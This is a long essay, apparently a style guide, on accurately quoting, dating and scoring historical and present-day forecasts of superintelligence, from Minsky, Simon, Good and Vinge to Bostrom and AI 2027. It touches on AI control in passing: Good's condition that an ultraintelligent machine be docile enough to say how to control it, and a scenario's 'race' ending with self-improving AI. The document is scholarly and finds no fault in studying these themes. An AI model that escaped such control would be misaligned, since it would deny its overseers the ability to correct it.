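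Minsky's own published writing is a better guide. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Someone who believed that in 1967 probably didn't think three years later that it might take four centuries, so the passage casts some doubt on Minsky's memory. It also casts some doubt on Darrach's figure, because a generation is much longer than three to eight years.

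Nobody can settle the matter without the rebuttal, which might show whether Minsky denied the whole prediction or only the number of years. Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy. Raphael complained of quotations that were "imaginary or completely out of context", which leaves both possibilities open.

Newspapers have repeated the quotation without this history. The Los Angeles Times (1997) introduced it as something Minsky "told Life magazine in 1970", which treats the disputed point as settled. A careful writer could put it this way:

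In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it.

For a writer who only needs an example of Minsky's optimism, the 1967 passage is the better source because he wrote it himself. The doubts about Darrach's article also apply to the other remarks it attributes to Minsky, including the popular one that computers might "keep us as pets". A writer who rejects the forecast because the article is unreliable but quotes the line about pets without a warning is being inconsistent.

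The article is also poor evidence of what other researchers thought. Darrach reported that "give us 15 years" was a common response to Minsky's timetable, and that everyone he asked agreed such a machine would come. But in the 1972 poll of computer scientists, only 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years.

Even careful checkers make small copying errors. Life printed that the machine "will begin to educate itself", but Muehlhauser's copy has "will be able to educate itself", which predicts only that it could. Searchable scans have errors too. In the text of one scan of the magazine, the headline "Meet Shaky" reads "neet Shaky", so the final check should be against the picture of the page.

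### Simon's "any work that a man can do"

Herbert Simon, an economist and another of AI's founders, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He published the sentence himself, so its wording doesn't depend on a reporter's account, but writers usually quote it without the surrounding passage.

In that passage, which Muehlhauser reprints, Simon was forecasting which jobs people would have in twenty years. The full sentence begins with "Technologically", and the next one begins with "Economically". Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work in rough, unpredictable surroundings. His examples include operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving that follow no set procedure, and face-to-face services.

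Comparative advantage is an idea from economics about who should do which job. Suppose that in one day a machine can process 1,000 invoices or repair 10 engines, while a person can process 10 invoices or repair 5 engines. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to repair one engine it could process 100 invoices, while the person could process only two in the time they take to repair one. If the machine processes invoices all day and the person repairs engines, they finish 1,000 invoices and 5 engines. If the machine repairs the 5 engines and then processes invoices, while the person processes invoices all day, they finish only 510 invoices. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in repairing engines, despite being worse at it than the machine.

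Muehlhauser thinks the passage makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like HLMI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many areas. This argument is only partly convincing because, as the engines show, a person can have a comparative advantage over a machine that is better at everything. Simon's economic point is therefore consistent with his technical one. The passage does rule out a common reading of the quotation as a forecast that machines would have taken everyone's job within twenty years, because Simon expected plenty of work for people.

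The technical claim may also be narrower than it sounds. Simon wrote that machines would have this ability "as I have argued earlier", so a checker has to read that earlier argument to learn what he meant by "any work". Even on the broadest reading, he predicted machines that match people, not ones that far exceed them, so the sentence belongs in a history of AGI forecasts and only indirectly in one of superintelligence forecasts. Unlike AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, it also doesn't require the machines to be cheaper than workers.

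Writers disagree about the date because the text exists in more than one edition. Muehlhauser dates the prediction to 1960, while writers who use the later edition date it to 1965. The choice moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. A citation should give the year of first publication and add the edition that the writer used, as in "Simon (1960; 1965 edition)". For the sentence itself, this would do:

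Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, although he expected people to keep doing the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage.

Simon's other well-known predictions can be misquoted in a different way. In a 1957 talk he said that machines would "in a visible future" handle a range of problems "coextensive" with the range that the human mind has handled. In the same talk he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He gave no date for the first prediction, so a writer who applies the ten-year deadline to it wrongly credits him with forecasting general machine intelligence by 1967.

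Accurate quotations from Simon and Minsky don't show what their field believed. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. The field's early record would look much more cautious if later writers had quoted Shannon as often as Simon.

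### Von Neumann and the word "superintelligence"

After President Trump renamed AI, news sites published explanations of where the word "superintelligence" came from. In September 2026, Business Today wrote that the mathematician John von Neumann first used the term in the early 1950s for the possibility that machines would surpass human intellect, but the article gives no source.

The usual source for von Neumann's views on the subject is *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

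The word in this passage is "singularity", not "superintelligence". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does when *x* reaches zero. Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines, and he doesn't date the conversation. It could have taken place at any time in his friendship with von Neumann, which lasted about 25 years, until von Neumann died in February 1957. The "early 1950s" date must come from another source or a guess.

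"Singularity" may not have been von Neumann's word. Ulam puts a remark by von Neumann in quotation marks, but in the next sentence he describes the conversation without any, writing only that it "centered on" the subject. The word and the opinion could have come from either man, or Ulam could have chosen the word when he wrote the article.

An earlier draft makes it unlikely that an editor removed the quotation marks. Ulam sent it in December 1957 to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the institute where von Neumann had worked. The draft, in the archived correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), has exactly the same sentence, also without quotation marks. Ulam revised other phrases before publication, changing the "divination" of new truths to "intuition" in a nearby paragraph, but not this sentence. Oppenheimer praised the article, replying that he "would not change a word",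 but nothing in his letter suggests that he had heard the conversation.

Vernor Vinge brought the passage to new readers by quoting it in his 1993 essay on the singularity. He correctly introduced it as Ulam's paraphrase, but then wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which can't be known from a paraphrase. He added, more cautiously, that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress" and not of superhuman intellect.

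The rest of Ulam's paragraph supports Vinge on this. It is about what people value in science, and its quoted remark is von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in present scientific questions. Ulam also recalls that after the Second World War, von Neumann thought an almost immediate calamity was extremely likely. The conversation could have been about war, social change or both. Readers who know the modern meaning of "singularity" can easily assume it was about intelligent machines, which Ulam never mentioned.

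This may be how the claim in the press arose. Vinge used "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so a writer who treats the two words as synonyms could turn Ulam's memory into the first use of "superintelligence". That is a guess, and von Neumann might have used the word in some letter or lecture. But whoever credits him with it needs to produce the document. Until then, a careful writer could use Ulam's memory without the claim about the word:

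In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

An article on the history of the word "superintelligence" can leave von Neumann out. It could begin instead with a text that contains the word, such as Bostrom's 1998 paper, as long as it doesn't call that text the first to use it.

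### Good's "last invention"

I. J. Good's 1965 paper contains the most quoted sentence about superintelligence, but people usually quote only the part that calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The rest of the sentence adds a condition, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat observes that writers almost always leave out the condition. One page of quotations from Good puts a full stop after "ever make", so a reader can't tell that anything is missing. Barrat also ends the sentence there at first, but he marks the cut with an ellipsis and restores the missing words a few paragraphs later.

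Without the condition, Good seems to promise that people can build one machine and leave all further inventing to it. The condition makes that promise depend on the machine's cooperation. Barrat also concludes that Good didn't expect people to know how to control the machine by themselves. This fits the wording, since the machine has to "tell us how".

Good's opening sentence in the 1965 paper claims that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so restoring the condition shouldn't turn the paper into a warning. Vinge quoted the condition in full but still thought Good hadn't pursued the most disturbing consequences of his argument. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the passage in which Good, after stating the condition, remarked that people seldom made "this point" outside science fiction. He might equally have meant the problem of control or the whole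 argument about an intelligence explosion.

Good himself also left out the condition in another sentence of the same paper, where he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century and would be "the last invention that man need make". A writer who quotes that sentence without a condition has copied it correctly. Only the sentence with the condition has the word "ever", so a quotation that ends at "need ever make" has been shortened.

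A fair wording keeps both halves:

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Paraphrases can change the meaning too. The headline on Barrat's article calls such a machine possibly "the last thing we ever invent", which suggests that people would stop inventing, perhaps because they had died out. Good wrote only that people would not *need* to invent anything more. They might continue for pleasure, as people still play chess although computers play it better.

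By the end of his life, Good might have changed his mind about the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. Barrat reports a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, at age 82, for an award from a computing society. Writing in the third person, Good quoted the sentence and suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". The note wasn't read aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got it from Good's former assistant, so a writer should cite it as Barrat's report of an unpublished note. It doesn't change what Good wrote in 1965, but anyone who presents the opening sentence as his settled view should mention it.

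Sources give different years for the paper. The title of flyingpenguin's page has 1964, and one online copy circulates as Good (1966). A library record at Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, lists the printed source as volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, copyright 1965, so 1965 is the year to cite.

### Rules for disputed, second-hand and shortened quotations

When a speaker has denied a quotation, the denial belongs beside it in the main text, because many readers never look at the notes. The writer should also give the date of the denial, since one made in the week of publication is stronger evidence than one made decades later. A denial isn't proof, so "Minsky denied saying this" is better than "Minsky never said this". Anyone compiling a chart of past forecasts should leave out disputed ones, or check that the result is much the same without them.

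For second-hand quotations, the verb should match the evidence:

| What the writer has | A suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The speaker's own publication | "Good wrote that..." |
| A reporter's interview | "Life quoted Minsky as saying that..." |
| A friend's recollection | "Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about..." |
| A later author's copy of the original | "Simon wrote, as quoted by Muehlhauser, that..." |
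| A claim with no source | None, until somebody finds the source |

Quotation marks are for words that a source presents as the speaker's own. If a writer quotes a paraphrase, the sentence has to make clear who wrote the paraphrase. Repetition doesn't make a quotation more reliable, because if twenty newspapers copy a line from Life, there is still only one source for it.

Most quotations need shortening, and leaving Shakespeare and the greased car out of Minsky's supposed prediction does no harm. A writer shouldn't cut words that limit the claim, such as "if", "provided that", "technologically" or a deadline. An ellipsis shows that words are missing but not that they were important, so it doesn't excuse such a cut. One check is to put the missing words back and ask whether the speaker now seems to be claiming less. If so, the writer should keep the words or paraphrase them in the same sentence.

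Statements from different parts of a text need separate quotation marks, and each needs its own date or deadline. For example, Simon's ten-year deadline for chess should not be attached to a different prediction.

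## Dating, restating and scoring old predictions

Once a writer has the right quotation, the next job is to work out what it commits its author to. Most old predictions leave something out, and people who score them often fill the gap without saying so. A fair restatement gives these five things, and says "not stated" wherever the author was silent:

- when the author wrote it, which can be years before it appeared in print
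- the event, in the author's own terms
- the date or range of dates
- the probability
- any condition

### Good's four guesses

I. J. Good is a useful case because he dated the arrival of very intelligent machines four times in about twelve years.

| Written | What he expected | When | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1958, published 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 | Not stated for the range, which applies only if it happens within 100 years |
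| Published 1962 | Machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Not stated |
| 1963 and 1964, published 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000 | More than 50% |
| Published 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Not stated |

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which is about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only "if it is done during the next 100 years", which he called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. He could still have thought there was a 40% chance that nobody would build such a brain before 2059. Reporting that Good expected one by 1989 may therefore greatly overstate his confidence.

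A useful artificial brain is not the same as an ultraintelligent machine, but Good thought the two would probably arrive at about the same time, because no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was nearly good enough to start designing better ones. A history of superintelligence forecasts can therefore reasonably include his guess about a useful artificial brain, as long as the entry keeps his wording.

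In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that "all this" would happen in 1978. He was referring to the preceding paragraphs, where he had described a machine with the potential of a baby Newton, giant monthly strides in medicine and a possible route to world government. He gave a margin of error for the cost, which works out to a range of $50 million to $5 billion, but none for the date.

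Good then wrote that he might be wrong, and that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval". These machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. This describes the chatbots of the early 2020s fairly well. Good didn't date this alternative, so it can't be scored, but a fair account of his 1978 guess should mention it.

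Good noted at the front of his 1965 paper that he finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, so we should measure how far ahead his third guess looked from when he wrote it, not from 1965. His guesses of "1978" and "within the twentieth century" are consistent, because anyone who thinks an event is as likely as not by 1978 must also think it more probable than not by 2000. The early draft date further weakens the claim that Good kept retreating, since he may have written the two guesses only a year or so apart.

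There is better evidence that Good had changed his mind by 1970. Muehlhauser (2016), citing the page, reports that Good (1970) gave "c. 1994 ± 10" in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. The paper's abstract has only "within a few decades", so someone who checked only the abstract would miss the date. Good's central guess was now 16 years later than his 1962 guess. It was 24 years away when he made it, compared with 16 years in 1962 and 20 in 1959.

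### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay contains three forecasts that people often treat as one. In the abstract, he wrote that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". In the body, he wrote that superhuman intelligence would be created in that time. He presented the essay in March 1993, so both deadlines fell in March 2023. To avoid a "relative-time ambiguity", he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

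The means to build a superhuman intelligence can exist for years before anyone builds one. If a developer built one in 2029 with chips and methods that already existed in early 2023, the abstract would have been right, but the sentence in the body would have been wrong.

The range is the version to score because Vinge offered it as the more specific one and later stood by it. Vinge (2010) repeated both dates in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk, but added a condition by calling the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. If a nuclear war had stopped all research in 2015, the 2010 forecast would therefore have been void rather than wrong.

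An online register of failed predictions handles this badly. Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge* gives the predicted arrival as 2023 and marks the case closed, because the thirty years ended without superhuman intelligence. It doesn't mention the range. The register would have a good case against the sentence in the body, but it quotes the abstract, and the absence of a machine in 2023 doesn't show that the means were absent. A fairer entry would be:

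Vinge wrote in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, but it did not. He also said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

### Bostrom's "first third of the next century"

Nick Bostrom's 1998 paper is harder to restate because it contains several forecasts with different levels of confidence. It outlines "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will exist within the first third of the twenty-first century, which he later took to mean by 2033.

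Bostrom began by estimating how much computing the human brain does. For an upper estimate, he multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he rounded to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The lower estimate, 10<sup>14</sup>, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked out how much computing a robot needs to do the job of the retina and scaled the result up to a whole brain.

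To estimate when computers would be that fast, he started with the fastest machine in December 1997, which managed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, and assumed that speed would double every 12 or 18 months. At that rate, computers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. (The upper estimate needs 16 doublings, or 16 to 24 years, so strictly the dates should be about 2014 and 2022.) AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such machines.

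Software was the weaker part of the argument. Bostrom expected researchers to copy the way the brain learns, and made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough to make this possible in about fifteen years, or around 2012.

| Part of the forecast | Date | Bostrom's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers reach 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second | 2004 to 2008 | Likely | Right: an IBM machine had done it by October 2005 |
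| Computers reach 10<sup>17</sup> | 2015 to 2024 | Likely | Right: between 2016 and 2018, depending on the measure |
| Neuroscience explains enough to copy the brain | About 2012 | A "wild guess" | Wrong |
| Superintelligence | By 2033 | Not stated in 1998 | Open |

AI did advance quickly after 2012, but by a different method from the one Bostrom expected. Developers train today's leading models with backpropagation, which he mentioned but thought would not scale well to large networks.

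He added four postscripts to the paper. In the first two, in 1998 and 2000, he reported that hardware was on or ahead of schedule. In the third, in 2005, he wrote that the fastest computer had passed the lower estimate for the brain, but that simulating a whole brain in the fine detail used by a Swiss project would take about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, 200 times his upper estimate. There had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

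Bostrom qualified the whole paper in its fourth postscript, from March 2008. He explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also make a case against. All things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

Bostrom's 1998 paper set out a case for superintelligence by 2033, and in 2008 he clarified that he thought this less likely than not. He made the clarification 25 years before the deadline, so he was not excusing a failed forecast. Writers who cited the paper before 2008 could not have known his probability. Writers today should report both the case and the probability, and if superintelligence does arrive by 2033, they should not credit him with predicting it.

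### Scoring a "more probable than not"

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

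Good's 1965 forecast needs a number before anyone can score it. Suppose that "more probable than not" meant 60%. No ultraintelligent machine existed by the end of 2000, so the score is (0.6 − 0)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.36. That is worse than a coin toss. But Good's words fit any probability above 50%, and the score depends heavily on which one we choose:

| Forecast | Score, since no machine came | Score if one had come |
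|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| A sceptic's 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Good's score is somewhere between 0.25 and 1, depending on how one reads his words, and is worse than the sceptic's on every reading.

Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good* marks the forecast incorrect. That is too harsh for a single forecast, because events given a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten. We would need many independent forecasts to learn whether a forecaster's 60% is reliable. Good's four guesses amount to little more than one failure, because all four had to miss if nobody had built the machine by the end of 2004.

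Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening. Reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while reporting 100% gives 0.40, because the forecaster expects to be wrong four times in ten and a wrong forecast at 100% scores 1.

### Scoring a range

"1994 ± 10" also lacks a probability. A statistician like Good might have used "±" to mean one standard deviation, which covers about 68% of the possibilities, or limits he was almost sure of. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast that the machine would arrive between 1984 and 2004, the prediction gets a Brier score of 0.46 at 68% and 0.90 at 95%.

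This method treats a near miss and a large miss alike. It also rewards vagueness, since a range from 1900 to 2900 is very likely to be right but is uninformative. Scoring the forecast at several dates is better. If "± 10" means one standard deviation, Good gave the machine about a 16% chance of arriving by 1984, 50% by 1994 and 84% by 2004. The Brier scores are 0.03, 0.25 and 0.71, which average 0.33. A forecaster who gave 1% at each date would score almost 0. If the machine had arrived in 2005, the scores for dates from 2005 onwards would show that Good had been nearly right.

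Vinge has already been right about the early end of his range. He said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superintelligence arrived before 2005. This was a substantive prediction, because Good's 1970 range fell almost entirely before that year.

### Scoring a forecast that hasn't expired

Nobody can give Vinge's range a final score until the event happens or 2030 ends, but the years that have passed already count as evidence.

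Suppose "surprised" meant that Vinge gave 5% to an arrival before 2005, 5% to an arrival after 2030 or never, and 90% to the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, spread evenly at about 3.5% a year. If 2026 ends without a superhuman intelligence, 22 of those years will have passed. Together with the period before 2005, they held 81% of his original probability. The remaining 19% consists of 14% for 2027 to 2030 and 5% for later or never. Scaling these up to total 100% gives about 73% for 2027 to 2030 and 27% for later or never.

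On these assumptions, the wait has made "later or never" five times as likely as it was, but the forecast still has a substantial chance of being right. It would be wrong to publish a poor score for Vinge on this basis, because the even spread is our assumption. If he had expected the event towards the end of the range, its absence so far would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

A forecast that something will happen by a given date can be scored as soon as it happens, or at the deadline if it doesn't. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters in one tournament gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. They will score 0.76 in 2030 if AGI arrives that year, but if it hasn't arrived by 2070, they will have to wait until then for their score of 0.02. The post also notes that nobody has tested superforecasters over such a long period.

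Smaller predictions can give some feedback before a main forecast expires. In his 1965 paper, Good wrote that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses a second by 1980. Processors reached that speed around 2000. In 1980, twenty years before his main forecast expired, a reader could have seen that hardware was well behind his timetable.

A correct prediction about an intermediate step is weaker evidence for the whole forecast than it seems. Bostrom's hardware dates were right, but human-level AI didn't follow when computers reached his lower estimate. Similarly, Moravec confidently predicted in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010. Boys Who Cried AI fairly concludes that his hardware extrapolation held but the capability didn't appear.

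### What collections of old predictions show

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of past forecasts. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI at about the human level. To compare these 95, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He replaced a range with its midpoint, and if someone gave a date only for superintelligence, he used that date for human-level AI.

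Reducing each prediction to a single year makes a graph possible but loses a lot of information. Under the midpoint rule, Vinge's range becomes 2017, and a reader of the graph would think he had been wrong since 2018. "Within the twentieth century" could be read as a deadline of 2000 or as a range starting in 1965, with a midpoint of 1982. Armstrong acknowledged that such phrases needed judgement calls.

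Armstrong and Sotala reported these results:

- The predictions disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common.
- About a third of the experts' predictions, 21 of 62, put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.
- Non-experts' predictions looked almost the same, with 13 of 33 in that range.
- The 15 predictions that had already failed looked like the rest.
- People did not tend to predict that AI would arrive just before their own deaths, as a popular theory held. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the author's expected death.

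The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the database had a column for how each person reached their prediction, but none for whether they were an expert. One possible entry was "expert authority", and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently counted the people with that entry as the experts. They agreed that this was an error. Several people, including Good and Moravec, were in both groups. The "experts" included Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed Minsky quotation in Life, and the non-experts included the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

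Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the authors actually did:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, although Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* finds that AGI researchers were often decades more optimistic than other AI researchers at the same point in their group's range. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that working on AGI gives better insight. The tendency to predict that AI is 10 to 25 years away remains after the correction in every group except "others".

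The joke that AI is always twenty years away is partly true of public predictions. It is less true of researchers in general, because people with an exciting date are more likely to publish it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports that median dates from surveys are about ten years later than those from voluntary public statements.

Another weakness is that the predictions come from a few circles of people who knew one another's work. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of them into groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit set of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one blogger, Alexander Kruel, held in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser gives 29 for the rest, but it must be 19 for the total to be 65 and for these three groups to make up about 70%, as he states.

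He found only three predictions from 1971 to 1992 in the collection. Moravec made two of them, and all three extrapolated from computer hardware. The people who assembled the collection worked for an institute co-founded by one of the 1990s futurists, so they may have found their own circle's predictions most easily. Grace and colleagues instead invited everyone who had published at certain leading AI venues to take their 2023 survey, so their 2,778 respondents are a far better guide to what the field thinks.

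### Do past failures count against present forecasts?

Sceptics often argue that people have been wrong about superintelligence since the 1950s, so people who predict it now are probably wrong too. This argument is sound only if the old forecasts cited are a fair sample of those made, and the new ones resemble them.

When every expired forecast of an event has failed, the record is less damning than it sounds, because any forecast that expires before the event first happens must be wrong. For example, every forecast of powered aeroplane flight that had expired by November 1903 was wrong, but the Wright brothers flew that December.

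We can estimate how much the wait itself should count. Suppose all we knew was that researchers had tried for 70 years, since 1956, without building a machine that everyone accepted as human-level. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for this kind of ignorance, gives the chance of success in the next $m$ years after $n$ years of failure as

$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1}$$

For the next ten years, that gives human-level AI a probability of 10/81, or about 12%. So the failures alone would justify doubting a forecaster who says 90%, but not claiming that it can't happen. Superintelligence would presumably be less likely over the same period.

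The rule treats all years alike, but Bostrom argued in 1998 that they differ. He wrote that AI researchers' computers in the 1970s and 1980s managed about a million operations a second, which he compared to an insect's brain. His lower estimate for a human brain was a hundred million times higher. He concluded that AI couldn't have succeeded then, whatever the researchers did, and that the shortage of computing power was about to end.

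That is a strong reply to anyone who relies on the failures of the 1970s, but a weaker reason for optimism. Computers passed his lower estimate in 2005 and human-level AI didn't follow, so hardware at that level can't have been the only obstacle. Armstrong and Sotala argue that a forecast based on computing power is sound only if its author shows that AI needs no new insights. They cite Bostrom's paper as an example of comparing computers with the brain, though he did discuss where the software would come from.

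It is hard to tell from the database whether today's forecasts resemble the failed ones. Armstrong and Sotala thought the similarity between the 15 failed predictions and all the others was a bad sign. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a problem with this. Suppose that in 1990 five people predict AI in 10 years and five predict it in 50, and that ten more people split the same way in 2010. By 2026 ten predictions have failed, all of them 10-year ones, because the 50-year ones haven't had time to fail. So if forecasters never changed, the failed predictions should have had shorter timelines than the full set. Since they didn't, the older forecasters may have differed from the recent ones.

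*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from AI Impacts, however, finds that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. If the earlier methods were bad, this similarity is some evidence against the later ones. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the similarity isn't surprising.

AI Impacts (2015) found that the six earliest predictions all gave shorter times than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, the same as six heads in a row. That figure assumes the forecasts were independent, but the early researchers talked to one another, so the result is less impressive. Still, it suggests that the founders were unusually optimistic, and that their failures are less informative about later forecasters than a simple count implies.

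People also mistake other disappointments for failed predictions of human-level AI. Many histories describe a second wave of AI hype in the early 1980s. Muehlhauser concluded that it was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. The companies that sold them often disappointed their customers, but few people were promising human-level AI at the time. In 1984 senior AI researchers warned of an "AI winter" if expectations rose too high.

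The old record gives much better support to the conclusion that forecasters are too sure of their dates. Good's ranges of 1972 to 1989 and 1984 to 2004 were both wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that every kind of prediction needed more uncertainty.

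More uncertainty means allowing for earlier dates as well as later ones. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, because it would take an unpredictable insight, and guessed that a proof probably wasn't close. The proof came in November 2026, and Mowshowitz credits it to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take until about 2050 to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, but an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. A sceptic who cites Good's errors should also cite this more recent one, which was in the opposite direction.

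Examining a forecaster's reasons is usually more useful than counting earlier failures. Muehlhauser tried to imagine what he would have believed in the 1960s. He was impressed by *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that criticised the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser judged that Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers hardly answered him. He thought that with fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, he might well have believed the hype. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with the sceptics, though he admitted that he couldn't read Dreyfus without knowing how the next fifty years turned out.

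## Quoting present-day forecasts

Present-day forecasters can object when their forecasts are summarized carelessly, as the AI Futures Project did in January 2026. Its post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, lists errors in articles by The Guardian, The Independent and others. The group also wrote to each outlet. According to the comments on the post, only one replied, and it denied that its article was wrong.

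A summary of a current forecast needs the same details as a fair restatement of an old one. For the forecaster to accept it, the summary should also give their definition of the milestone and any later revision.

### The milestones in AI 2027

The group's best-known work is a story from April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its own research. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The numerical forecasts are in separate papers. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define four milestones:

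- **Superhuman coder.** It does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder and 30 times as fast. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** It does the whole job of the best AI researcher, including choosing experiments, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher.** Its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median one.
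- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI).** It has a lead of that kind over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the leads in doublings. If the best chemist is four times as good as the median chemist, the lead is two doublings. An ASI would then have to be four doublings ahead of the best chemist, or 16 times as good. This is more definite than Bostrom's "greatly", although nobody has a scale for measuring how many times better one diplomat is than another.

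| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed to be March 2027 | None |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| ASI | December 2027, in the "race" ending | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

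The last two columns give conditional forecasts, which assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that nobody increases the computing power for training after that. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance on each side, so under these assumptions Kokotajlo and Lifland saw at least a 10% chance that ASI would not arrive this century.

The median dates are close together because the AI at each milestone speeds up work on the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that humans alone would need 19 years to get from the second milestone to the third. If AI made the research 25 times as fast, it would take about nine months. At 250 times, the speed they expected by the third milestone, it would take less than one month. Their simulation, in which the speed rises along the way, gave about four months. But the 80% range for their 19-year estimate ran from 2.3 to 380 years, and in December 2025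 they added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

### A story's year and its authors' medians

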